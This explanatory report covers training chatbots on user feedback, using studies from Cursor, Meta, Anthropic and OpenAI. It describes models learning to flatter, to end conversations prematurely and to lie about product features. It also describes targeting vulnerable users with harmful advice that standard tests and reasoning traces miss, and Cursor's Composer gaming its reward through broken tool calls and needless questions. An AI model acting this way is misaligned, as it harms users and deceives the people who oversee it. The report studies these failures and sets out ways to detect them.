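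An alternative is to leave the model unchanged and filter its output. According to a 2022 analysis that Jackson and colleagues cite, GitHub Copilot had a small separate model that scored each situation on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the last suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor wanted to train its main model to make no suggestion when one wasn't needed, since that model already analyzes the code.

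The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both models had the same number of opportunities, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The improvement came almost entirely from removing suggestions that programmers would have rejected.

Cursor avoids much of the missing-ratings problem, because a programmer either accepts a suggestion or doesn't. But a constant error no longer cancels out, because the reward for showing nothing stays at 0. Suppose programmers are in a hurry and accept suggestions 10 percentage points more often than the suggestions deserve. The model will then show suggestions that have only a 15% chance of being useful. A company that fixes the reward for showing nothing therefore needs to know how good its suggestions are, not just how they rank against each other.

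The method also needs fresh data, because the calculation used to adjust the model is valid only for suggestions made by its current version. Cursor therefore has to release each update to users before it can take the next training step. Each round takes one and a half to two hours.

### Learning from single ratings

A company can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train a reward model or to train the chatbot directly. A reward model can score answers that no user has seen, and staff can test it before they rely on it. Training the chatbot directly is simpler and cheaper, but the chatbot then learns only from answers already in the log.

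When an annotator ranks two answers to the same prompt, the topic and the rater's mood can't explain the preference. Thumbs ratings lack this control, so a thumbs-up on one conversation and a thumbs-down on another may reflect differences in the answers, the questions or the people.

Han and colleagues tested how much this matters on a public dataset of annotators' preferences. They kept one answer from each pair, labeled it good or bad according to whether it had won, and trained a reward model on these single labels. The model predicted annotators' preferences only 3% less accurately than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples. This is encouraging, but the researchers chose which answers to keep at random, whereas in a real log the users decide which answers get a label.

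The best-known method for learning directly from single ratings is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point, and that they feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) based KTO's training objective on these findings.

For each logged answer, KTO calculates r, the logarithm of how much more likely the new model is to write that answer than the starting model was. It compares r with a reference point z, an estimate of how far the new model has drifted in general. The training program then tries to maximise the average of

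- λ₁ × σ(β(r − z)) for answers that users liked, and
- λ₂ × σ(β(z − r)) for answers that users disliked.

The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The model gains from making a liked answer more likely only if that answer's likelihood rises by more than the general drift, z. Changing everything raises z too and removes the gain, so the model has to learn what specifically made the answer good. Because σ flattens at both ends, examples that strongly disagree with what the model has already learned have little effect in KTO. This protects training from mislabelled ratings, but it may also keep the model from learning things that are correct but difficult. The setting β controls how quickly the flattening begins.

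The weights λ₁ and λ₂ compensate for an imbalance between liked and disliked examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting them so that the total weight of the liked examples is 1 to 1.5 times that of the disliked ones. With one thumbs-up for every ten thumbs-down, each thumbs-up should therefore count 10 to 15 times as much as each thumbs-down.

The researchers compared KTO mainly with DPO, a popular method that also does without a reward model but needs pairs of answers. KTO performed as well as DPO or better on models with between 1 billion and 30 billion parameters. With one 7-billion-parameter model, KTO still outperformed DPO after the researchers had deleted 90% of the liked answers. But they again chose which answers to delete at random, so the remaining ones were typical of the original set. The experiment shows that KTO still works well when liked answers are scarce, but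 it doesn't show how well KTO works when the missing ones are of a particular kind.

The three styles show why reweighting can't correct selection bias. Together they received 835 thumbs-up and 1,055 thumbs-down, so the recommended range gives each thumbs-up about 1.3 to 1.9 times the weight of a thumbs-down. On a simple weighted count, B scores highest throughout that range. A overtakes B only if a thumbs-up counts more than nine times as much as a thumbs-down, and the company would have no reason to choose such a weight based on the ratings.

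KTO also weakens the cancellation described earlier. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the best possible model unchanged but alters the values that KTO uses, if its reference point stays fixed. KTO doesn't need two answers to the same question. If people who ask about tax complain about everything, most of the logged answers on tax will count as bad, and training will push the model away from its previous answers on tax.

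### Training Meta AI to earn hearts

Meta's experiment with Love Reactions (hearts) is the fullest public test of user feedback as a reward. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with user retention. Among new users, a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. These are correlations, and people who already liked the chatbot may have been more likely both to give hearts and to come back.

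Given one message with a heart and one without, the reward model scored the message with the heart higher about 85% of the time. The team also used the model to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts in live tests.

Then the team trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. The weights on helpfulness and safety were 0.7 and 0.3 in all three.

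| | Hearts weighted 0 | Hearts weighted 0.1 | Hearts weighted 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts per message | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in testing | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The evidence for the larger gain is strong, with a 95% interval of about 19% to 37%. The 95% interval for the smaller gain is just under 1% to 19%. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many.

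The fall in helpfulness is harder to judge because the score comes from a reward model trained on comparisons, so its zero point is arbitrary and a 16% drop has no fixed meaning. The absolute difference of 0.25 is more informative. If every answer's score had fallen by that amount, we would expect annotators to prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time, which is a noticeable but moderate loss.

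The heart-trained versions sounded more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their answers stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people had already given most of them.

The models also learned to say goodbye. Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the highest weight sometimes tried to end conversations that the user hadn't finished. When one user typed gibberish, it wished them a fantastic day and said goodbye, then did so again after each further message. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

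The farewells can't directly account for much of the 28%. The share of messages with "bye" rose by about 2 percentage points, and if each was twice as likely as average to get a heart, they would add only about 2% to the total. But there may be an indirect effect, because the test measured hearts per message. A chatbot that asks fewer questions and says goodbye sooner will tend to have shorter conversations. If each conversation still ends with the same chance of a heart, the rate per message goes up even though users are no more pleased.

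The reward model also learned from the hearts to score refusals low, since users rarely give hearts to refusals. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to preserve safe behavior. For the farewells, they suggest counting the heart reward only when the helpfulness score is already high, so that a cheerful goodbye to someone who is still asking for help would not earn it.

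### How much user feedback should count

Han and colleagues preferred the version with a weight of 0.1, which kept most of its helpfulness and showed no repeated goodbyes. They found that weight by trying several, and there is no general formula for it. A company can still calculate which of two answers a given weight would favor. Suppose the main reward prefers a candid answer to a flattering one by 0.2, and the user-feedback reward prefers the flattering answer by 0.5. The flattering answer gets the higher combined reward when user feedback has more than 40% of the main reward's weight.

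Something like this may have happened with GPT-4o. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it believes that the new thumbs reward and the update's other changes together weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI's early view was that each change had looked beneficial by itself. A company can therefore reduce the influence of its main reward by adding other rewards, even if it leaves the main one unchanged.

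At the cautious end, Nie and colleagues decided against training Meta's AI characters directly on predictions of user behaviour. They had built models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, and found four problems:

- Users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question and saved it for the final answer, so the model favoured long answers over asking what the user meant.
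- Thumbs-up clustered at the end of conversations, among the thanks and good wishes, so the model favoured flattery.
- The balance of positive and negative ratings differed between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the model could predict ratings by recognising the use.
- The model paid too much attention to the user's mood earlier in the conversation and too little to the latest answer.

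The last two should cancel when training compares answers to the same prompt, since the use and the earlier mood are the same for every answer. They still do harm, because a model can predict ratings from the topic and the mood without learning much about what makes an answer good. Some of the 85% accuracy of Meta's heart predictor may likewise come from recognising affectionate conversations.

Nie and colleagues used the predictions only as an additional score for ranking candidate answers, then picked some of those answers for the model to imitate. This limits the damage because a flattering answer can be picked only if the existing models would write it, and the main reward model's score also affects the ranking.

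### Staying close to the starting model

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model measures distance by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities separate. Training then maximises

average reward − τ × KL divergence from the starting model,

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution has a simple form. For any two answers to a prompt,

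new odds = starting odds × e^(difference in reward ÷ τ).

Suppose the starting model gives nine candid answers for every flattering one, and the reward model mistakenly scores the flattering answer 1 point higher. With τ = 1, the share of flattering answers rises from 10% to 23%. With τ = 0.5 it rises to 45%, and with τ = 0.1 the model flatters almost every time. The penalty controls how far the mistaken reward can move the model but doesn't correct the direction.

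A strong penalty restrains good changes as much as bad ones. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) describes the general trade-off, in which too much penalty limits learning and too little allows unwanted drift. The penalty also can't remove a fault that the starting model already has. If the company keeps updating the model it measures drift from, as Nie and colleagues did by averaging in later versions, the limit moves with the chatbot.

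A reward model is reliable only for the kind of answers it was trained on, which is the argument for restraint. For example, a reward model trained on user conversations scored the twelfth version of Meta's AI characters above the previous version 70.7% of the time, far more than usual. A second reward model, trained on conversations from internal testing, scored it higher only 43.7% of the time. With real users, the depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a large gap between the two reward models' results as a warning and aims to keep a new version's win rate below 65%.

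### Rating the outcome

The timing of a rating can also make it less accurate for some answers than for others. Someone who has just been told that a television has every feature they want is pleased, whether or not it's true. A truthful answer gains an advantage over a false one only once the television arrives.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping assistant. A customer needed a particular feature, such as 8K resolution, and had to choose between three products or buy nothing. Only the assistant could see the full specifications. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the feature scored −1. Buying a product with the feature scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

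In one experiment, an assistant was trained on ratings given at the end of each conversation by a language model playing the customer. As training went on, the ratings rose but the outcomes got steadily worse, until the average outcome was below zero, meaning the customer would have done better to buy nothing. The assistant had learned to claim that products had features they lacked.

For a second assistant, the researchers used what they call hindsight feedback, in which they simulated what happened after the purchase and showed the result to the simulated customer before asking for a rating. This works because the assistant can influence what a customer expects from a product but not what the product turns out to be. Even if the simulation makes mistakes, the assistant can't gain by persuading the customer to believe them.

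The team then tried versions of both assistants on 200 people.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at the end of the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Outcome score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share with regrets | 64% | 23% |

At the end of the conversation, people rated the two assistants almost the same. A company with only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one, and might have picked the other. However, the shopping task is unusually clear-cut, because the product either has the feature or it doesn't. The consequences of advice about a marriage or a career are much harder to simulate.

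Measuring feedback too soon can reverse a result, as a case from marketing shows. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) analyses a test of about five push notifications in an online marketplace. Users who responded on the same day were more likely to buy something later, so same-day response seemed a sensible reward. But the notifications with the most same-day responses tended to lead to the fewest purchases, with a correlation of about −0.8. When the researchers measured responses over a longer period, the correlation became positive. Five notifications are very few, but the case shows that a signal can predict which users will buy and still fail to identify which messages lead to more purchases.

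OpenAI came to a similar view of its April update. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

A company that waits a week to ask for ratings can't update its model every two hours, as Cursor does. Fewer people will also respond, and those who do may be the ones for whom the advice went unusually well or badly.

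## How models learn to raise the score without improving

A feedback metric can be a good guide to which model users prefer until a company starts training on it. Meta's heart predictor worked well on versions of the chatbot that Han and colleagues hadn't trained to earn hearts, but training on it produced the unwanted goodbyes. Likewise, Nie and colleagues rejected training directly on their predictions of user behaviour, though these had ranked successive models much as their main reward model did.

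A metric may correlate with quality only in the kinds of answers that models already give. In a log of those answers, the friendly ones may also tend to be the useful ones, so a score that responds to friendliness looks like a measure of usefulness. Training makes high-scoring answers more common whatever the reason for their score, and a model can usually become friendlier more easily than more useful.

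The score can differ from quality either because the reward model mispredicts how users would react or because users react well to an answer that doesn't serve them. Much of the disagreement about whether user feedback is safe to train on seems to come from people having different errors in mind.

### A true reward that rises and then falls

By 2022, researchers had often seen chatbots get worse when trained too hard against a reward model, but measuring the decline carefully would have taken a great many human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a chatbot against the smaller models and tracked its scores from both the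 smaller models and the large one.

The smaller model's score kept rising. The true reward rose with it at first, then levelled off and fell.

The team measured how far the chatbot had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. They tried reinforcement learning, which changes the chatbot itself, and best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n answers and the reward model picks one. The results fitted two formulas:

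- true reward = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling
- true reward = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α reflects how fast the true reward improves early on, and β reflects how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. With best-of-n sampling, the true reward peaks at d = α ÷ 2β, and the gain is gone at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the gain is gone at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. A company that watches only the reward model's score can't tell when it passes the peak. The team chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, then checked its predictions on samples of up to 60,000.

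Simple random errors in the reward model would not produce this fall. Picking high-scoring answers would select some that were good and some that were merely lucky. If both the true rewards and the errors followed a bell curve, the real share of each point gained would be

variance of true reward ÷ (variance of true reward + variance of error).

If the variances were equal, half of every gain would be real, and further optimisation would still help. The observed fall suggests a worse kind of error, such as the reward model consistently overrating a type of answer that training makes more common.

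Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, but beyond that, extra comparisons raised the true reward and reduced the decline. The KL penalty helped less than extra data. It kept the chatbot closer to its starting point, but at any given distance the true reward was no higher than without the penalty, so it acted like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

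*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later reported that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that don't use a separate reward model, with GPT-4's preferences standing in for true quality. A company therefore probably can't avoid the decline by training the chatbot directly on ratings. Correcting for answer length, which a model can easily exploit, didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

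Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for how the curve depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the company allows, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K).

The rule closely fitted the experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons. It implies that a company should let the chatbot move further from its starting point as it collects more data, but that this distance should grow much more slowly than the data. Increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to a million raises log M from 9.2 to 13.8, which increases the achievable gain by about 22%.

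The rule assumes that the choice of which answers to compare doesn't depend on their quality. Thumbs ratings violate that assumption, so a limit based on the number of logged ratings could be too loose.

Aouad and colleagues also cite methods that reduce the decline, such as combining several reward models or scoring answers more pessimistically. These methods address the reward model's mistakes, but they can't help if users themselves approve of bad answers.

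### Simulated users who reward bad advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what happens when users approve of bad answers. Language models simulated the users and rated each answer from 1 to 10. The simulators were very bad at leaving only occasional ratings when asked to, so the team counted the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.

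The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to behave safely. In each of four settings, the researchers trained it on the ratings with KTO, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

| Setting | Why users rewarded bad answers | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | They wanted approval for a harmful habit | To encourage drug use, theft or violence, sometimes with practical advice |
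| Booking help | They couldn't see that the booking system had failed | To say the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | They enjoyed the risky choice at first and rated later answers more highly | To leave out the dangers and encourage the choice |
| Political questions | They liked agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one conversation, the trained chatbot told a transplant patient that missing a dose of anti-rejection medicine probably wouldn't make a huge difference. Such behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. This surprised the researchers, because their method doesn't search for new strategies and can only reinforce what the chatbot happens to write. Small differences in how warmly it responded to a bad idea apparently gave the method enough to start from. The same pattern appeared in another model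 family, Gemma-2, in models with up to 27 billion parameters.

The kind of selection bias described earlier can't explain these results, because equal numbers of conversations received a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down, and the ratings accurately reflected what the simulated users thought. A company that corrected perfectly for missing ratings would still have trained this chatbot to give bad advice.

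### Why 2% of users can be enough

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only some users vulnerable to this kind of manipulation. The chatbot received notes on each user's background, which implied that the vulnerable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Everyone else gave good ratings only to sound advice. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in those users and behave properly with the rest. It still did so when the notes didn't describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

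Suppose that encouraging a harmful habit raises a vulnerable user's rating by 1 point and lowers anyone else's by 1 point. If the chatbot encourages everyone, the average rating changes by 0.02 − 0.98, or −0.96. If it encourages only the vulnerable users, the average rises by 0.02. In general, if encouragement gains a points with vulnerable users and loses b points with others, it pays whenever

chance that this user is vulnerable > b ÷ (a + b).

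Whether a chatbot can raise its score by treating vulnerable users differently depends on how well it can recognise them. If the clues are clear, this can work even when such users are rare. Vulnerable users may also have disproportionate influence. If they make up 2% of users but rate five times as often as others, they leave about 9% of the ratings.

Standard tests mostly failed to detect the change. Williams and colleagues ran their trained chatbots through two published tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. The scores often barely moved even when every simulated user in training had been vulnerable, and when only 2% had been, the scores were no different from the original model's. The test questions probably lacked the personal details that triggered the harmful answers. The researchers compare this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, except that no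 attacker planted it.

Another language model that read the chatbot's answers to the training prompts could recognise open encouragement of harmful behaviour, but it often missed the subtler steering in the booking and advice settings. An outside evaluator without those prompts couldn't run this check.

### Safeguards that hid the problem

The researchers added ordinary safety examples to the training data, but even when these made up as much as 75% of it, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. The examples did improve the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the safeguard was working.

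Filtering worked better, but not reliably. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to steer users away from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather. Users might never notice that they had been talked out of a trip, though they would eventually discover a false booking.

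In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the chatbot could still become consistently harmful by learning from borderline conversations that the filter let through. A filter can therefore remove the worst examples and still leave others that push the model in the same direction.

The researchers also let a chatbot write out its reasoning before it answered. The reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, so a search for admissions of bad intent would have found few.

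These experiments show that a chatbot can learn to exploit vulnerable users when users reward bad advice, but not how many real people would reward it, how often they would rate it, or how large the effect would be in a real product. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of their settings are unrealistic, since the booking system keeps failing and the risky choices turn out well. They didn't test the chatbots on real users because that would have been expensive and might have raised ethical problems. The language model that played the users may have given high ratings to answers that no person would. The chatbot was also trained mainly on ratings, whereas Meta gave hearts a small weight alongside helpfulness and safety.

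### What Claude's users approved of

There is some evidence that real users give good ratings to conversations that may harm them. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues classified more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude from late 2024 to late 2025. They looked for three kinds of risk:

- Distorted beliefs, as when Claude confirms a user's unfounded suspicion that neighbours are spying on them.
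- Distorted values, as when a user lets Claude decide whether their partner is a bad person.
- Distorted actions, as when a user sends a break-up message exactly as Claude wrote it.

Interactions with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than interactions overall. This was true across subject areas, so the difference isn't simply because people rate personal advice more kindly than code.

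The ratings changed when there were signs that harm had actually occurred. When users appeared to have acted against their own values, often saying they regretted it, the share of thumbs-up was well below the baseline. The same was true when their value judgements seemed distorted. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs-up than average, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

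The link between regretted actions and low ratings is partly circular, since the classifier identified many of these cases by looking for expressions of regret. It probably missed others, because a user who gives the advice a thumbs-up, sends the message and regrets it the next day may never return to the conversation.

Sharma and colleagues also point out that each rating applies to a whole conversation and that nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. Anthropic adds that people tend to rate conversations that stand out, so the sample probably contains too many of the best and worst conversations. Some of the difference may also come from which users leave ratings, as with the agreeable style B in the previous section.

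A company that trained only on these thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would reward risky conversations, whether the ratings were high because users were satisfied or because dissatisfied users didn't leave ratings.

The researchers then tested whether one of Anthropic's own reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, had the same fault. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to overstep, generated 32 answers to each, and selected the answer that the reward model scored highest from larger and larger groups. If the reward model had scored risky answers higher, their share of the selected answers would have risen as the groups grew, but it changed little.

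The reward model therefore didn't reproduce the raters' apparent preference, but it didn't correct the problem either. The test was fairly mild, since choosing the best of 32 answers gives a KL divergence of about 2.5 by Gao and colleagues' formula, compared with about 10 in their largest best-of-n test. Stronger training might have revealed such a preference. The model that classified the answers also sometimes gave similar answers different labels.

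The same paper offers a rough check on the 2% figure from the simulations. Anthropic's reported rates imply that about 2% of a separate sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations showed moderate or severe signs of vulnerability, such as acute distress or a major life crisis. The two figures don't measure the same thing, because many vulnerable people would not reward bad advice, but the comparison suggests that the group in the simulations was not implausibly large.

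### Longer conversations as the goal

Some earlier projects aimed to keep people talking. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models to predict users' behaviour on Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. At each turn, the chatbot wrote several answers, usually four, and the app showed the one the reward model scored highest. This made conversations up to 70% longer.

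In one experiment, the team gave new users chatbots with different reward models and followed them for 30 days.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different answer | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version that lengthened conversations most had the smallest gain in retention, so a company that judged the three versions by conversation length would have picked it. However, the retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the difference between the last two rows may be chance.

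Chai also asked users to rate 5% of answers from one to four stars, and 84% of the ratings were four stars. A reward model trained to predict four-star ratings barely lengthened conversations, while one trained to predict three stars or more lengthened them by about 10%. When most ratings are the highest possible, the few low ones may carry more information.

The team didn't measure whether longer conversations or more frequent visits were good for users. Williams and colleagues point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms known to optimise for user feedback, including Chai. This overlap doesn't show that training on user feedback caused the harmful answers.

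Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, examined how this kind of target affects a model's answers. They used 3.1 million messages written by BlenderBot, an earlier chatbot from Meta, and people's replies to them. For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict it, had BlenderBot write 20 candidate answers, and chose the highest-scoring one. Crowdworkers compared the chosen answers with the original chatbot's, and a language model checked them for controversial or unfriendly content.

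| Signal | Lead over the original, in percentage points | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original) | n/a | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| The user replies | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The user replies with at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| The reply is positive and has at least 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| The reply is joyful and has at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

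Optimising the chatbot to get any reply from users made it more provocative, perhaps because people find it hard to ignore a provocation. The version optimised for long replies had the widest lead in crowdworkers' preferences, but it was also unfriendly more often than the original. It would have come out best in a test of overall preference, which would not have detected the increase in unfriendliness.

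Seeking joyful replies from users halved the share of controversial answers. But Pang and colleagues warn that reducing controversy might also discourage conversations about injustice or personal misfortune. All the percentages are multiples of 0.5, which suggests a sample of about 200 answers per version, so the smaller differences may be noise.

### How Composer avoided penalties

Programmers' reactions should be a better guide to quality than the length of a chat, because code either works or it doesn't. But Cursor's coding agent, Composer, which reads files, runs commands and edits code for the user, still learned ways to avoid a bad score. In each training cycle of about five hours, Jackson and colleagues run automated tests on the new version and release it if they see no significant decline.

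In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These results are encouraging, but Cursor gives no margins of error, and the measures seem close to the ones it trains on. Response times also fell by 10.3%, which could have made users less irritable even if the code was no better. On Chai, adding one second of delay shortened conversations by 3%.

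At first, Cursor discarded any training example that contained an invalid tool call. A tool call is an instruction to do something outside the conversation, such as open a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded attempts received no penalty.

Suppose success earns 1 point and failure loses 1 point. A task with a 30% chance of success then has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7, or −0.4. A broken call receives no score. Training makes genuine attempts at such tasks less likely because they usually lose a point, so broken calls become a growing share of the model's responses to those tasks.

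The model's own behaviour created this selection bias by determining which attempts went unscored, whereas with thumbs ratings users determine which answers go unrated. The unscored attempts were mostly ones the model would have failed. The team fixed this by counting broken calls as bad outcomes. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they discovered the problem.

Composer also learned to ask questions to avoid risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the code it changed, so an answer that changed nothing couldn't lose points for bad code. Clarifying questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged unnecessary ones. Without intervention, Composer would have edited code less and less often. The team noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise Composer's behaviour.

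Meta had the opposite problem with its AI characters. Training them on predicted thumbs-up discouraged clarifying questions, because users rated the final answer instead. Whether a model learns to ask too many questions or too few may depend more on which part of the conversation the company scores than on what users want.

### When real users make cheating harder

Jackson and colleagues argue that a live product gives a model more opportunities to cheat than a simulation does, but that real users make cheating riskier. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and there may be nothing outside the test to expose it. Programmers who need working code will notice if the code doesn't work. The team therefore treats each exploit as evidence of a bug in its training system.

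The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), about a system that recommends videos, similarly argues that reward models are vulnerable to hacking and that training on viewers' actual reactions is preferable. In A/B tests, training on viewers' reactions increased watch time by 0.610% and video views by 0.647%, while training on a reward model increased them by 0.537% and 0.505%.

These differences are small, and the reward-model method was at a disadvantage because the developers had the resources to generate trial recommendations for only 1% of users. The test also can't rule out the more worrying kind of gaming, because watch time would still have risen if the system had learned to recommend videos that people watched compulsively and later regretted.

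Both arguments are convincing when the error is in the reward model. If the model overrates some type of answer, real users will like those answers less than predicted, and fresh feedback can correct the mistake. This doesn't help when users themselves approve of bad answers. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, every round used new ratings of the latest chatbot, yet the chatbot kept getting better at winning approval for harmful advice.

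User feedback is therefore hardest to game when users soon find out whether an answer worked and the chatbot can't talk them into thinking it did. This is the case when a programmer's code crashes, but not when the code has a hidden security flaw or when the chatbot tells someone that their suspicions about a neighbour are correct.

The company also has to record the failures that users notice. Composer's broken tool calls probably annoyed people from the start, but Cursor was throwing those examples away. Jackson and colleagues write that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. The two exploits they describe show that a reward can easily fail to capture what users want, even when the users are hard to fool.

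They expect feedback to become rarer but more informative as coding agents work for hours without supervision, because users will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. Ratings should then be a better guide to quality, but each missing or misleading one will matter more.

### Signs that a model is gaming its score

The most direct sign of gaming is a training score that keeps rising while an independent measure of quality stops improving or falls. This measure could be an expert audit of randomly chosen conversations, as long as the company doesn't also train on the results. The company has to repeat the audit during training, because quality usually rises before it falls and a good early result is weak evidence about later versions.

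A company can also count simple behaviours, such as how often the model edits code, asks a question, refuses a request or says goodbye. None of these has a correct rate, but a sudden change is a reason to read some conversations. The company can track the share of attempts that receive no score in the same way. If that share grows mainly on difficult tasks, the model may be learning to avoid being scored.

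Testers can check for targeting by giving the model the same question with different notes about the user. Williams and colleagues found that a chatbot could give sound advice to one version of a person and harmful advice to another. Differences in tone may be harmless, but whether the model tells someone to keep taking their medicine shouldn't depend on how trusting they seem. The tests should include realistic background notes from the product, since the question alone may not trigger the behaviour.

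Finding rare harms requires larger samples or a more careful choice of conversations. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 Claude conversations. At that rate, a random audit of 400 conversations would have a 74% chance of including none, and a company would have to examine about 3,900 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The company can find cases faster by sampling more heavily from sensitive subjects. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, values or actions in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

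## Deciding whether to release a model that users rate highly

In April 2025, OpenAI had a new version of GPT-4o that users in an A/B test liked but some of the company's testers distrusted. OpenAI released it to everyone on Friday 25 April and began withdrawing it the following Monday.

### How the update got through

OpenAI usually tests several changes together on the public. It says staff first test many small adjustments separately, then combine them into one model and evaluate the combination. The April update combined several changes, including changes to the use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and fresher data. One of the changes was a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

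Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never used thumbs ratings this way before, after collecting them for years. Only the separate reward was probably new. OpenAI had already used feedback from ChatGPT users to make GPT-4 more factual, and *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the affair, describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of teaching its models how to behave.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that engineers made many versions of the update, kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and gave those to some users in an A/B test. The clear winner was a version known internally as HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

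Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then gave HH what the company calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. The team thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI gives a milder account, in which some testers felt the model was slightly off and some were more concerned about its tone and style, but no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy among themselves but those discussions never reached the formal review. But they give different impressions of how clearly staff had warned the decision-makers.

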